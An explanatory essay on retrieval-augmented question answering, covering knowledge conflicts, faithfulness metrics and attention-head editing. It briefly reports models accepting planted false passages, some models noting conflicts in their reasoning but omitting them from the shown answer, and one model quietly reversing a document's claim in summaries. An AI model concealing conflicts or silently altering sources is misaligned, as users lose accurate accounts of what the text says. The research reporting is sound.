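# Can editing a language model's internal components make its answers more faithful to retrieved passages?

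## Answering questions from retrieved passages, and what can be edited inside the model

Retrieval-augmented generation (RAG) is a way of answering questions with a search system and a language model. The search system, or retriever, finds the few passages in a large collection of text that best match the question. The language model reads those passages along with the question and writes an answer. Chatbots that search the web and assistants that answer from a company's files work roughly this way. Researchers call the task open-domain question answering when the questions can be about anything and nobody gives the system the right document beforehand.

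Lewis, Perez and colleagues (2020) introduced the name RAG in *Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Knowledge-Intensive NLP Tasks*. They split a copy of Wikipedia into 21 million passages of 100 words. One neural network turned each passage into a vector (a list of numbers), and another turned the question into a vector of the same length. The retriever then returned the K passages whose vectors had the largest inner product with the question's, where K was 5 or 10 in training. To produce the answer, they gave the passages one at a time to a generator, BART, which had 400 million parameters, and combined the resulting probabilities. Later experiments mostly put the top passages into a single prompt.

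Such a system can get a fact from the model's trained weights, which Lewis and colleagues call its parametric memory, or from the searchable collection, which they call its non-parametric memory. An operator can swap the collection when facts change, which is much easier than retraining the model. Retrieval also made the answers better. On Natural Questions, a standard set of test questions, their best system matched the reference answer 44.5% of the time, while a model with 11 billion parameters reached 36.6% from memory alone. The system still uses parametric memory after retrieval. Of the questions for which no retrieved passage contained the right answer, it answered 11.8% correctly. Parametric memory helped in those cases, but it does harm when a retrieved passage contains the right answer and the model gives an outdated one from training.

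Most of the experiments on this problem take their realistic questions from *Natural Questions* (Kwiatkowski, Palomaki and colleagues, 2019), a dataset of real, anonymised Google queries of eight words or more. Annotators saw each query with a Wikipedia page from the top five search results, and marked a long answer (typically a paragraph) and a short one (typically a name or phrase) if the page had them. For example, the query "what color was john wilkes booth's hair" has the short answer "jet-black". The public training set has 307,373 questions. Kwiatkowski and colleagues report that in 37% of them, the question was reasonable but the annotator found no single paragraph, table or list on the page that answered it, so a page can rank high in a good search engine without containing the answer. For open-domain tests, researchers keep the question and the short answer and use a retriever to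 find passages. A passage that contains the right answer is called a gold passage, and one that is on the topic but does not answer the question is called a distractor passage.

### When the passage and the model disagree

Suppose a user asks for the capital of France, and the retrieved passage reads "The capital of France is Rome." The model learned in training that the capital is Paris. Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict* to introduce knowledge conflicts, in which the passage and the model's parametric memory (what it learned in training) give different answers and the model has to produce one of them.

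Whether it produced the right one depends on the standard. An answer is faithful if the retrieved passage supports it, whether or not the passage is true. An answer is correct if it is true, whatever the passage says. Crossing a true or false passage with an answer that follows it or doesn't gives four cases:

| The passage gives | The model answers | Faithful? | Correct? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | Paris | yes | yes |
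| Paris | Lyon | no | no |
| Rome | Rome | yes | no |
| Rome | Paris | no | yes |

With a true passage the two standards agree. With a false one they come apart, and the model cannot satisfy both.

The Lyon row represents the case that motivates this line of work, because a model's memory goes out of date, though the example itself looks far-fetched since any usable model knows about Paris. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, give the example of a model trained while Argentina were football world champions, which then receives a text saying that Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model that still answers Argentina is both unfaithful to the text and wrong. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ParamMute*, looked for such cases in existing question sets with accurate passages. From 7,314 Natural Questions items, they kept those where the model had a stable answer from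 memory and two judging models agreed on whether that answer contradicted the passage. It did in 572 items and was consistent with the passage in 3,010.

In the first row of the table, the passage gives Paris and the model answers Paris, so we can't tell from the answer whether the model copied it or recalled it. If the passage gave Rome and the model answered Rome, the answer almost certainly came from the passage. This is why many experiments plant false passages and count a false answer as a success if it matches the passage.

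How often models follow a planted falsehood varies widely. Fouilhé and colleagues ran 47,299 prompts like the France/Rome one, covering 218 countries, on 31 models with up to 32 billion parameters. On average, the models gave the memorised capital 30% of the time, and larger models tended to do so more often. Rewording the question alone could change that share by up to 95 percentage points within a single model. The baseline for any reported gain in faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the prompt.

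*Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested newer and larger models on 450 questions, each preceded by a one-sentence false claim. Claude Sonnet 4.6 accepted the claim 99.1% of the time and GPT-5.5 98.4%. When the models committed to their own answers before seeing the claim, these rates fell to 85.1% and 84.0%, and the models kept their answers more often on well-known facts than on obscure ones. The instruction had an even larger effect. The five models in the study nearly always followed the document when told to use only the document, but followed it between 6% and 71% of the time when told to use their own knowledge. A single blunt sentence is much easier to follow than five long retrieved passages, so these results probably overstate how well the models would follow retrieved text. Still, they suggest that ignoring the passage is not a fixed trait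 of language models, and that editing a model is only worthwhile if it works better than a well-written prompt.

### The parts of a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers, the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each one, the residual stream. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer contains a set of attention heads and a feed-forward layer, and both work by adding something to the vector:

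$$x^{l+1} = x^{l} + a^{l} + m^{l}$$

Here $x^l$ is a token's vector as it enters layer $l$, $a^l$ is the summed output of that layer's attention heads, and $m^l$ is the output of its feed-forward layer. After the last layer, the model turns the final token's vector into a probability for every possible next token. In the running example, any information that favours Paris or Rome has to reach this vector before the model answers.

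An attention head moves information between tokens. For each token it computes a query, a key and a value, by multiplying the token's vector with learned matrices. It then compares the query of the current token with the keys of the tokens before it, and the better the match, the more of that earlier token's value it brings over:

$$\mathrm{Attention}(Q,K,V) = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

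The softmax turns the match scores into positive weights that sum to one. Dividing by the square root of $d_k$, the number of entries in a key vector, keeps the scores from growing too large. If a head's query at the end of the prompt matches the key at "Rome", the head will put most of its weight there and add information about Rome to the final vector. Other heads add information about Paris. Jin and colleagues call the first kind context heads and the second kind memory heads.

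Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out two features of this design that matter for editing. First, the heads in a layer run independently and their outputs are added together, so it makes sense to remove one and leave the rest. Second, the queries and keys determine which tokens a head attends to, while the values and an output matrix determine what it copies from them, so researchers can change either without changing the other. GPT-2 XL, a small model by current standards, has 1,200 heads.

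The feed-forward layer moves nothing between tokens. It processes each token's vector separately, and researchers often describe it as a lookup table:

$$\mathrm{FFN}(x) = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

Each $a_j$ measures how strongly the token's vector matches the $j$-th stored pattern, and $w_j$ is what the layer writes when they match. On this view, much of the model's factual knowledge is stored in these tables, including the link between France and Paris. Jin and colleagues found that disabling early feed-forward layers badly hurt the model's predictions, while in later layers attention carried the answer to the final token. Someone editing the model to make it less likely to answer "Paris" could therefore change either the tables that store the link or the attention heads that retrieve it.

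### What an edit can change

"Editing" here covers five operations, all of them on the parts just described.

- Zeroing a head. The head's output becomes a vector of zeros while the model runs, and its term drops out of the sum. Jin and colleagues call this pruning. Zero enough heads that favour Paris, and Rome should win.
- Scaling a head. Its output $h$ becomes $\alpha h$. A factor above 1 strengthens the head, one between 0 and 1 weakens it.
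- Changing attention weights. The head keeps running but looks somewhere else. Jin and colleagues set the weights from the final token to "Rome" to zero, as a way of finding out how the model gets its answer. An editor who wants more faithful answers would do the reverse and raise the weights on the passage.
- Damping a feed-forward layer. Every $a_j$ shrinks by a factor $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. Huang and colleagues do this in the layers that are unusually active when the model gives unfaithful answers.
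- Adding a steering vector. The hidden state $x$ becomes $x + \alpha v$, where $v$ is a fixed direction. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of such methods, describe the common recipe for $v$: average the hidden states over prompts that produce the wanted behaviour, do the same for prompts that produce the opposite, and subtract.

All of these edits affect more than the component they target. Later layers take the altered sum as input, so removing one term also changes what they compute. Zhang and colleagues also warn that a component often has several functions, and that suppressing it because of one may damage the others.

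All five edits can be made while the model runs, without changing its weights, so switching an edit off restores the original model. Other methods change the weights permanently. *Steer2Edit* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2026) converts a steering vector into small permanent changes to particular heads and neurons, so the edited model runs with no extra step. The two kinds of edit are sometimes equivalent. For example, zeroing a head on every input gives the same answers as permanently zeroing its output matrix. But a run-time edit can be applied to only some questions, while a weight change applies to every question, regardless of what the retriever returned.

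Editing a model's internal components requires access to them. Si, Li and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Study of Training-Free Methods for Trustworthy Large Language Models*, note that such methods work only on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The company that trained a closed model could also edit it. Its customers can't, but they can still rewrite the prompt. Hagström, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *CUB*, group methods for changing how a model uses its passages into four families: prompting, fine-tuning, internal edits and changes to decoding, the step that picks each next token from the model's probabilities. Context-aware decoding, a common alternative to internal edits, changes decoding by boosting tokens that the passage has made more likely, without changing the model's components.

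### The cost of following a wrong passage

Can an edit of this kind raise faithfulness without costing correctness when the retrieved text is wrong? A little arithmetic shows what would have to be true. Take only the questions on which passage and memory conflict. Let $p$ be the share in which the passage is right, $m$ the share in which memory is right, and $f$ the share in which the model follows the passage; otherwise it answers from memory. If the model follows true and false passages equally often, the share of correct answers is

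$$f\,p + (1-f)\,m$$

and an edit that raises $f$ by $\Delta$ changes that share by $\Delta(p-m)$.

Suppose the passage is right in 70% of conflicts, memory is right in 20%, and both are wrong in the remaining 10%. An edit that raises $f$ from 60% to 90% then increases correct answers from 50% to 65%. If the passage is instead right in 20% of conflicts and memory in 70%, the same gain in faithfulness lowers correct answers from 40% to 25%.

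An edit that pushes the model equally hard towards every passage therefore makes sense only if the retriever is more reliable than the model's memory. It often is, which is the reason for using retrieval, but it may not be when the collection contains errors or somebody has planted text to mislead the model. *When Context Misleads* (2026) treats retrieved text as neither always authoritative nor always suspect. To do better, an edit would have to raise $f$ more for true passages than for false ones, which requires some sign, in the text or in the model's activations, of which passages are true.

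## How faithfulness is measured, and how it differs from correctness

Testing whether an edit makes a model more faithful means judging whether each of hundreds or thousands of answers followed its passage. Researchers mostly use automatic scores for this. Each score compares the model's answer with either the true answer, the passage, a planted false answer, or the answer the model gives without a passage. The same answer can get full marks on one score and zero on another, so a claim like "faithfulness rose by six points" means little unless the reader knows which score was used.

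### Counting shared words

Adlakha, BehnamGhader and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Correctness and Faithfulness of Instruction-Following Models for Question Answering*, proposed one simple score for each standard. Recall measures correctness, by looking for the words of the reference answer in the model's response:

$$\mathrm{Recall} = \frac{\text{reference-answer words that appear in the response}}{\text{words in the reference answer}}$$

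K-Precision (the K is for "knowledge") measures faithfulness, by looking for the words of the response in the passage:

$$\text{K-Precision} = \frac{\text{response words that appear in the passage}}{\text{words in the response}}$$

The passage plays no part in Recall, and the true answer plays no part in K-Precision.

The older standard was exact match, which counts a response as correct only if it matches the reference answer word for word, apart from details like capitals and punctuation. That works badly for chatbots, which answer in sentences. If the reference is "London, England", the response "One Direction are from London, England" scores zero. Human annotators judged 961 of 1,200 responses correct, but only 22% of those were marked as correct under exact match. Recall correlated much better with the annotators' judgments (a rank correlation of 0.60, against 0.27 for exact match).

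K-Precision did less well, with a correlation of 0.50 on 544 responses. One reason is that a response can take most of its words from the passage and still get a detail wrong, and changing one number in a copied sentence lowers K-Precision very little. In one example, the passage gave a dragonfly's cruising speed as about 9.9 miles per hour, and GPT-3.5 wrote "about 10-15 miles per hour".

The two scores can also rank real models in opposite orders. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 scored higher than Flan-T5, an older Google model, on Recall (58.0% to 54.0%) but much lower on K-Precision (65.5% to 94.0%). Flan-T5 gives short answers that stick to the passage, while GPT-3.5 adds material from outside it.

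### Planting a false answer

When the passage and the model's memory agree, word counts can't show whether the model copied its answer or remembered it. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem by rewriting the passages. They took Natural Questions items whose answer is a person, date, number, organisation or location. A program then replaced every mention of the answer in the gold passage with another answer of the same type, drawn at random from the dataset. In one passage, the United States declares war on Germany in April 1917. The swap replaces "Germany" with "Taiwan", which becomes the answer the model is supposed to give. Items built this way are known as NQ-Swap.

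Longpre and colleagues kept only the questions that the model answered correctly with the original passage. They then used exact match to sort its answers to the altered passage into three groups: the substituted answer (a share $p_s$), the original answer ($p_o$) and anything else. The share $p_s$ is the faithfulness score. To measure the pull of memory, they defined a memorisation ratio:

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s}$$

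Their models, trained on Natural Questions, rarely gave the substituted answer more than half the time, and the ratio rose with model size. In *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts*, Chen, Zhang and Choi (2022) later got the ratio below 3.6% on Natural Questions with a model trained with many passages per question.

The ratio leaves out the "anything else" group, which can be large. Jin and colleagues use two rates that keep it in. If $f_m$, $f_c$ and $f_o$ are the numbers of answers that match memory, match the passage and match neither, then the memory usage rate and the context usage rate are

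$$RM = \frac{f_m}{f_m+f_c+f_o}, \qquad RC = \frac{f_c}{f_m+f_c+f_o}$$

Both rates are needed. An edit that turned every "Paris" into "Lyon" would reduce RM and the memorisation ratio to zero but leave RC unchanged. Something similar happened when Huang and colleagues tried a prompt meant to make Llama-3-8B follow the passage. On Natural Questions, the memorisation ratio improved from 21.4% to 14.3%, but the share of answers that matched the passage also fell, from 53.1% to 49.3%, so the model relied less on its memory without making better use of the passage.

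The binary context utilisation score (BCU), which Hagström and colleagues use in their benchmark, covers irrelevant passages as well. Let $\hat t$ be the token the model predicts, $t_C$ the token that the passage supports, and $t_M$ the token the model predicts when it sees the question alone. Then

$$\mathrm{BCU} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if the passage is relevant and } \hat t = t_C \\ 1 & \text{if the passage is irrelevant and } \hat t = t_M \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

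Passages with a planted false answer also count as "relevant". Hagström and colleagues average the score separately for gold, conflicting and irrelevant passages, and report how much each method changes it compared with the unmodified model.

### Judging longer answers

None of this works well for an answer of several sentences, where some claims may come from the passage and others not. The usual approach is to split the answer into units and check each one:

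$$\text{support} = \frac{\text{units of the answer that the passage supports}}{\text{all units of the answer}}$$

Measures of faithfulness differ in how much text they check at a time and in what does the checking. *Luna* (2024) uses an entailment model, a small network trained to decide whether one text follows from another, to label every token of the answer as supported or unsupported. *How to Get Your LLM to Generate Challenging Problems for Evaluation* (2025) adapts K-Precision and Recall to whole answer points and makes them all-or-nothing, so an answer passes K-Precision only if the documents discuss every point in it. A large language model with written instructions can also do the checking. Under the prompt printed in *Reasoning's Razor* (2025), an answer fails if it contradicts the context or adds information that the context does not contain.

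Such judges vary in reliability. In the 2023 comparison by Adlakha and colleagues, GPT-4's verdicts on faithfulness had a correlation of 0.55 with people's, only slightly better than K-Precision, and GPT-3.5's had a correlation of 0.24. Newer setups seem to do better. *The Attribution Blind Spot* (Yu, Xing and colleagues, 2026) reports a kappa of 0.86 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance) between human and automatic labels on paragraph-length answers.

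### Five answers, scored every way

In the France example, the passage reads "The capital of France is Rome," and the model's stored answer is Paris. The table shows scores for five invented answers to the question. Recall uses the true answer, Paris, as its reference. The word counts ignore capitalization and punctuation. BCU takes the first word as the model's prediction, and the judge applies the rule from *Reasoning's Razor*.

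| Answer | Recall | K-Precision | Exact match with "Rome" | Counts towards | BCU | Judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rome | 0 | 1.00 | 1 | RC | 1 | pass |
| Rome, according to the text | 0 | 0.40 | 0 | RC | 1 | pass |
| The capital of France is Paris | 1 | 0.83 | 0 | RM | 0 | fail |
| Paris | 1 | 0 | 0 | RM | 0 | fail |
| Paris, although the text gives Rome | 1 | 0.33 | 0 | RM | 0 | fail |

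Recall ranks the three Paris answers highest because it measures correctness, while BCU and the judge rank them lowest. The faithfulness scores also differ from each other. K-Precision is higher for "The capital of France is Paris", which contradicts the passage, than for "Rome, according to the text", which repeats the passage's claim, because five of the six words in the first answer appear in the passage. Both answers fail exact match.

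The summary rates differ too. Under exact match, one answer counts as "Rome", one as "Paris" and three as other, so the memorisation ratio is 50%. A person reading the answers would put RM at 60% and RC at 40%.

Users would probably prefer the last answer, but it scores badly on every measure of faithfulness. It would count as faithful under a looser rule that only requires the response to mention "Rome".

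### When a high score means something else

Recall is the easiest score to misread as a measure of faithfulness. Jin and colleagues tested open-domain question answering on 1,000 Natural Questions items. They gave the model the top five retrieved passages, made sure that at least one was relevant, and scored the answers with Recall. They describe the improvement from pruning heads as more faithful use of the passages. But when a passage correctly gives Paris, the answer "Paris" earns full Recall whether it came from the passage or from the model's training. Recall also doesn't penalize length, so "Paris, or possibly Lyon" scores as well as "Paris". A gain in Recall shows that more responses contain the right answer, which is useful, but attributing the gain to the passages would also require knowing which questions the model can answer without them.

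NQ-Swap has nearly the opposite problem. The answer that counts as faithful is false by construction, so a model with a perfect score would be wrong on essentially every question. The dataset can test whether a model is able to follow a text that contradicts its memory, but not whether it should. It has no items in which following the passage makes the answer right, so an edit that made the model read more carefully could get the same score as one that made it more gullible.

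The swaps are also imperfect. When Longpre and colleagues had people read a sample of the altered passages, the readers picked out the intended answer 82% of the time, against 91% for the originals. Some swaps produce absurd text. Ju, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Faithfulness-QA*, a newer dataset of 99,094 items made in much the same way, give the example of an actor born in "Amritsar, Illinois", where the program had replaced "Chicago". A model that doesn't give the swapped answer is marked wrong, even if it rejected the passage because of a real error like this one.

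Jeripity Venkata argues that such leftovers explain much of the disagreement between earlier studies. Models resist crude swaps, but when Xie and colleagues (2024) gave them fluent passages written to support a false answer, the models accepted the passages about 96% of the time. The studies also used different models, so the passages' plausibility is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

When a passage is irrelevant, BCU measures whether the model keeps the answer it gives without a passage. Suppose a model answers that the capital of Australia is Sydney, and it is then given a paragraph about Australian sport. If it still answers Sydney, it scores 1. If it changes its answer to Canberra or "I don't know", it scores 0. This is a sensible way to test whether irrelevant text distracts the model, but a high score on irrelevant passages doesn't mean that the answers are true.

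Adlakha and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a faithful model should decline to answer when the passage doesn't contain the answer. They told models to reply "I don't know" in that case and counted how often the models did. On Natural Questions, GPT-3.5 declined 98.4% of the time with an irrelevant passage, but it also declined 47.4% of the time with the gold passage, which does contain the answer. When the passage lacks the answer, BCU gives full marks for answering from memory and none for declining, the reverse of this measure. The choice between them depends on what the system is for. A legal assistant that must cite its documents should probably decline, while a general chatbot should probably answer.

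The irrelevant passages differ in difficulty too. Adlakha and colleagues used the passage ranked 1,001st in the search results. For Natural Questions, Hagström and colleagues had a model pick the most relevant paragraph on the gold passage's Wikipedia page that didn't contain the answer, which is a much harder distractor.

### Did the passage cause the answer?

All the faithfulness scores above compare the answer with the passage, so an answer that matches the passage scores well even if the model would have given it without the passage. Yu and colleagues call this the attribution blind spot. They tested whether an answer depends on the passage by changing the passage and checking whether the answer changed too.

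They did this with items adapted from NQ-Swap and the model Llama-3.1-8B, keeping only questions for which the model gave the memorised answer when it saw no passage. Each of 113 questions then appeared with six kinds of text:

| Text shown to the model | Memorised answer | Planted answer | Other |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage that agrees with memory | 99.1% | 0.0% | 0.9% |
| Passage with the planted answer | 31.0% | 63.7% | 5.3% |
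| The planted passage, paraphrased | 34.5% | 64.6% | 0.9% |
| The planted passage, shuffled | 60.2% | 31.9% | 8.0% |
| Unrelated text of the same length | 88.5% | 7.1% | 4.4% |
| Evidence for both answers | 64.6% | 7.1% | 28.3% |

In the first row, 99.1% of the answers match the passage, but the model had already given those answers without the passage, so the match is not evidence that it used the passage. In the second row, the passage changed the answer in nearly two thirds of cases, which is evidence that the model used it. Rewording the passage made almost no difference, and unrelated text had little effect, so the changes were mostly due to the passage's content.

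The shuffled row is surprising because the model still gave the planted answer in almost a third of cases after the passage had lost its word order. Some answers that count as following the passage on NQ-Swap may therefore be closer to picking up a prominent name. This is a reason for caution about edits that strengthen copying, although the evidence is thin, with 113 questions and one 8-billion-parameter model.

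As Yu and colleagues point out, the swap shows what the model does with a passage that contradicts its memory, but not where "Paris" came from when the passage was true. A model may well use an ordinary passage and disregard an odd one. Signals from inside the model can't yet identify the source of an answer when passage and memory agree. The size of the change in the model's hidden state between the agreeing and the contradicting passage predicted very well which answer the model would choose (0.96 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), but only on the conflicting items.

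Huang and colleagues built a benchmark called CoFaithfulQA from six question sets. It contains conflicts in which the passage is right and the model's memory is wrong, so it doesn't use planted falsehoods. A model that gives the passage's answer is both faithful and correct, and it probably didn't get the answer from memory, because it consistently gave a different one without the passage. This seems the most informative of the designs for judging whether edits help real users, though it doesn't cover cases in which the passage is wrong.

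### How current models score

On CoFaithfulQA, unmodified Llama-3-8B gave the passage's answer 53% of the time for Natural Questions and 78% for SQuAD, a set of questions written about Wikipedia paragraphs. The other four sets fell in between. The model gave a wrong answer from memory in 7% to 14% of cases. So it often failed to give the right answer even when the passage was accurate, but most of these failures did not come from repeating what it had memorized. On Natural Questions, about a third of its answers matched neither the passage nor its memory.

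The same model followed passages far less often when they contained planted falsehoods. On the simplest part of ConFiQA, a benchmark of counterfactual passages, it answered from the passage 26% of the time and from memory 39% of the time. The questions differ, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that results on planted falsehoods can overstate how often a model will reject a true correction.

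Llama-3-8B is a small model from 2024. Larger and newer models rarely ignore a short, clear passage when answering a simple factual question. In Jeripity Venkata's test, Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 97.6% of the one-sentence falsehoods, about as many as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. The exception was Llama 4 Maverick, which accepted 94.7% of the falsehoods about obscure subjects but only 72.0% of those about famous ones.

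*FaithEval* (Ming, Purushwalkam and colleagues, 2024), the best-known benchmark in this area, has 4,900 items of three kinds. In about 2,400, the passage is on the topic but lacks the answer, and the model should reply "unknown". In 1,500, the documents contradict each other, and the model should reply "conflict". In the remaining 1,000, the passage supports something plainly false, such as wood being magnetic, and the model should give the answer the passage supports. A response counts as correct if it mentions the expected answer.

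The 18 models from 2024 failed most strikingly when the passage didn't contain the answer. Every model scored lower than on the original passages, by 13.6 to 68.4 percentage points. Phi-3-medium had the largest drop, from 75.8% to 7.4%, although it was instructed to answer "unknown" when the information was missing. *Thomson* (2026), which describes further training of frontier models for uses that include legal work, tests models on the first two kinds of item but not the false ones.

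Newer results seem to support that choice. In *Choosing a Side is not Enough*, Luo, Rath and colleagues (2026) gave five recent models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 5, false passages on multiple-choice questions that all five could answer correctly from memory. Some passages came from FaithEval and some from an older conflict dataset, and the rest were new, realistic documents on health, economics and psychology. The models chose the passage's false answer in most cases on every dataset except FaithEval, apparently because its claims were too absurd to believe, though FaithEval counts rejecting them as a failure.

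Luo and colleagues also found that the models mentioned the conflict in only about a third of responses. Every model was much more likely to keep the true answer when it mentioned the conflict. Gemini and the two open-weight models often noted the conflict in their reasoning but left it out of the answer shown to the user. An exact-match score on the answer letter doesn't measure whether or where a model mentions the conflict.

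There is one area in which strong models still depart from their sources fairly often. Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, asked models to summarise pairs of documents that were identical except for one central claim, which the model would accept in one version and reject in the other. Their measure, the FaithGap, is the difference in how often the summary reports the claim as written:

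$$\text{FaithGap} = \text{FaithRate}(\text{agreeing}) - \text{FaithRate}(\text{opposing})$$

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had the largest gap with a plain prompt, 32.3 points. It reported opposing claims faithfully 66.7% of the time. Within the Llama 3.1 family, the gap grew from 7.2 points for the 8-billion-parameter model to 26.1 for the 70-billion one.

Summarising is a different task from answering questions, and many of the documents contain health misinformation or social prejudice. Nearly half of Claude's responses to opposing documents of that kind were open refusals, which count as unfaithful under this measure. In about 1% of those cases, Claude quietly reversed the document's claim, which is much worse. Still, these departures seem to result from training on what a model should and shouldn't repeat. Zahraei and colleagues found that the gap grew most during preference training, in which a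 model learns to favour responses that people or other models rate more highly. Editing the heads that recall capitals or birthplaces may not reduce that gap at all.

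## Finding the attention heads that copy from passages

A model has hundreds or thousands of attention heads, so a researcher has to find the ones that copy from a passage or recall from memory before editing them. In *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models*, Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) showed that this was possible for knowledge conflicts. They paired every country with every wrong capital, which gave 62,992 prompts like the France/Rome example, and ran them through small open models. Their main results come from Pythia-1.4b, which has 384 attention heads.

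### Attributing the answer to single heads

Every head adds its output to the residual stream, so its direct contribution to the answer can be calculated separately. Let $r_h$ be the output of head $h$ at the last token of the prompt, and $W_O^h$ the head's part of the output matrix. The model scores each possible next token by comparing the final vector with a stored vector for that token, written $u$ here. The head's push towards the passage's answer is then

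$$D_h = (r_h W_O^h)\cdot(u_{\text{Rome}} - u_{\text{Paris}})$$

A positive value means the head pushes the model towards Rome, and a negative value means it pushes the model towards Paris. The calculation leaves out the head's indirect effects, which occur when later layers use its output.

Yu, Merullo and Pavlick computed this for every head on 200 prompts, half of which the model had answered from the prompt and half from memory. The values varied from batch to batch, but some heads consistently favoured either memory or the prompt. The researchers called these memory heads and in-context heads (context heads here).

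They then tested the candidates by multiplying a head's value vectors by a factor $\alpha$, which scales the head's output by $\alpha$. On the 200 prompts, the best factor for the strongest memory head was −0.7. A negative factor reverses the head's output rather than just silencing it, so a head that had been raising the score of Paris now lowers it.

On the full set of prompts, reversing this one head raised the share of answers that followed the prompt from 26% to 86.2%, and cut memorised answers from 43% to 4%. Strengthening the best context head raised that first share by only about 12 percentage points, and hardly helped when the false capital was a well-known city. Increasing memorised answers was harder still, as strengthening the memory head raised them only from 43% to 50%.

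Some of the large gain came from answers that had been neither Paris nor Rome, which fell from 31% of the total to about 10% after the edit. Most of them repeated the country's name, as in "Antigua and Barbuda is the capital of Antigua and Barbuda". After the edit, more than 90% of responses began with "The capital of [country] is", up from 13%. So the edit also got the model to reuse the prompt's sentence, which makes it much easier to copy the city at the end.

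The edit did not carry over to other kinds of fact. With the same heads and factors on CounterFact, a dataset covering products, people and many other subjects, the model gave fewer of the prompt's answers and fewer memorised answers, and more invalid ones. The memory head's weights may explain this, since the words it promotes most strongly are largely geographic, such as "Italian", "Naples" and "Greece". The head seems to deal with places in general and to act as a memory head on questions about capitals. Another head, four layers earlier, had a similar effect on capitals.

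### Scoring heads by what they copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for heads that copy any kind of text. They used the needle-in-a-haystack test, in which a model has to find one sentence (the needle) in a long, unrelated text. In their example, the needle recommends a sandwich in Dolores Park as the best way to spend a sunny day in San Francisco. The score for each head works as follows:

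1. Insert the needle into the text and ask a question that only the needle answers. Check that the model can't answer it from memory.
2. Let the model write its answer one token at a time. At each step, note the input token to which the head gives the most attention.
3. Count a copy if that token is inside the needle and is the same as the token the model is writing. When the model writes "sandwich", the head must be attending most to "sandwich" in the needle.
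4. Divide the number of needle tokens copied in this way by the length of the needle.

If $g_h$ is the set of tokens that head $h$ copied and $k$ is the needle, then

$$\text{retrieval score}(h) = \frac{|g_h|}{|k|}$$

A head that copies nine tokens of a ten-token needle scores 0.9. Wu and colleagues averaged the score over about 600 tests per model, using three needles, 20 text lengths from 1,000 to 50,000 tokens, and ten positions in the text. They called a head a retrieval head if its average was above 0.1.

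Only 3% to 6% of heads passed in each of the models studied, which spanned four families. Between 45% and 73% of heads scored exactly zero. The scores of a base model and its chat version had a correlation above 0.8, so further training changed them little. Scores from different model families were almost uncorrelated, so the search has to be repeated for every new family.

The score measures where a head attends, while the calculation by Yu, Merullo and Pavlick measures what a head writes. A head could attend to "sandwich" at the right moment without contributing to the model's choice of that word. The score also counts only literal copies. Zhang, Yin and colleagues drop that requirement in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*. They select heads by how much attention the question's tokens give to the relevant text in a handful of examples from real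 tasks.

### What happens when the heads are masked

To test whether the model needs these heads, researchers mask them, which has the same effect as pruning, and compare the result with masking the same number of other heads at random. When Wu and colleagues masked the top 20 retrieval heads of a long-context version of Llama-2-7B, it scored 63.6 on the needle test, against 94.7 with 20 random heads masked. With its retrieval heads masked, the model still wrote fluent sentences, but it recommended things like visiting the Golden Gate Bridge instead of the sandwich.

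The effect was similar for questions about recent news articles, which the model could not have memorised. The F1 score, a measure of word overlap with the right answer, dropped by 9.2 points with 50 retrieval heads masked and 23.1 points with 100, while random masking made no significant difference. Masking retrieval heads hardly changed performance on multiple-choice exam questions that the model answered directly from memory. But when the model wrote out its reasoning on school maths problems, accuracy fell from 45.1% to 2.0% with 100 retrieval heads masked, and to 21.3% with 100 random heads masked. Retrieval heads apparently also carry numbers from the question and earlier steps into the next step of the reasoning, so editing them to improve faithfulness to retrieved passages can also affect how the model reasons.

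In *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025) masked up to 100 retrieval heads in Llama-2 chat models and found that answers became less faithful as they masked more heads. The models answered questions from CLAPNQ, a dataset with paragraph-length answers, and received one gold passage and four other Wikipedia passages with each question. To measure faithfulness, a checking model judged whether the passages supported each sentence of the answer.

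Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026) ran the newest of these tests in *HeadMem*. They found heads by running each question without the text and measuring how strongly its tokens matched the answer's position in the text. Masking just 16 of these heads badly hurt two newer models' performance on a mixture of lookup tasks in texts of 32,000 tokens. For a stricter control, they drew their random sets from the same layers as the detected heads. The table gives the median over many such sets.

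| Model and test | Heads masked | No masking | Detected heads masked | Random heads masked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, faithfulness | 100 | 80.1 | 35.9 | 77.1 |
| Llama-2-13B, faithfulness | 100 | 80.1 | 41.1 | 75.1 |
| Llama-2-70B, faithfulness | 100 | 86.4 | 51.5 | 88.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lookup | 16 | 82.5 | 54.4 | 79.3 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, lookup | 64 | 82.5 | 7.1 | 48.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, lookup | 16 | 71.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |

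The 70B result is the most striking of the first three because 100 heads are only 2% of the heads in the 70B model, compared with about a tenth of those in the 7B model. In the row for 64 heads, removing that many at random lowered the model's score by 34 points, so a large drop after masking means little without a control.

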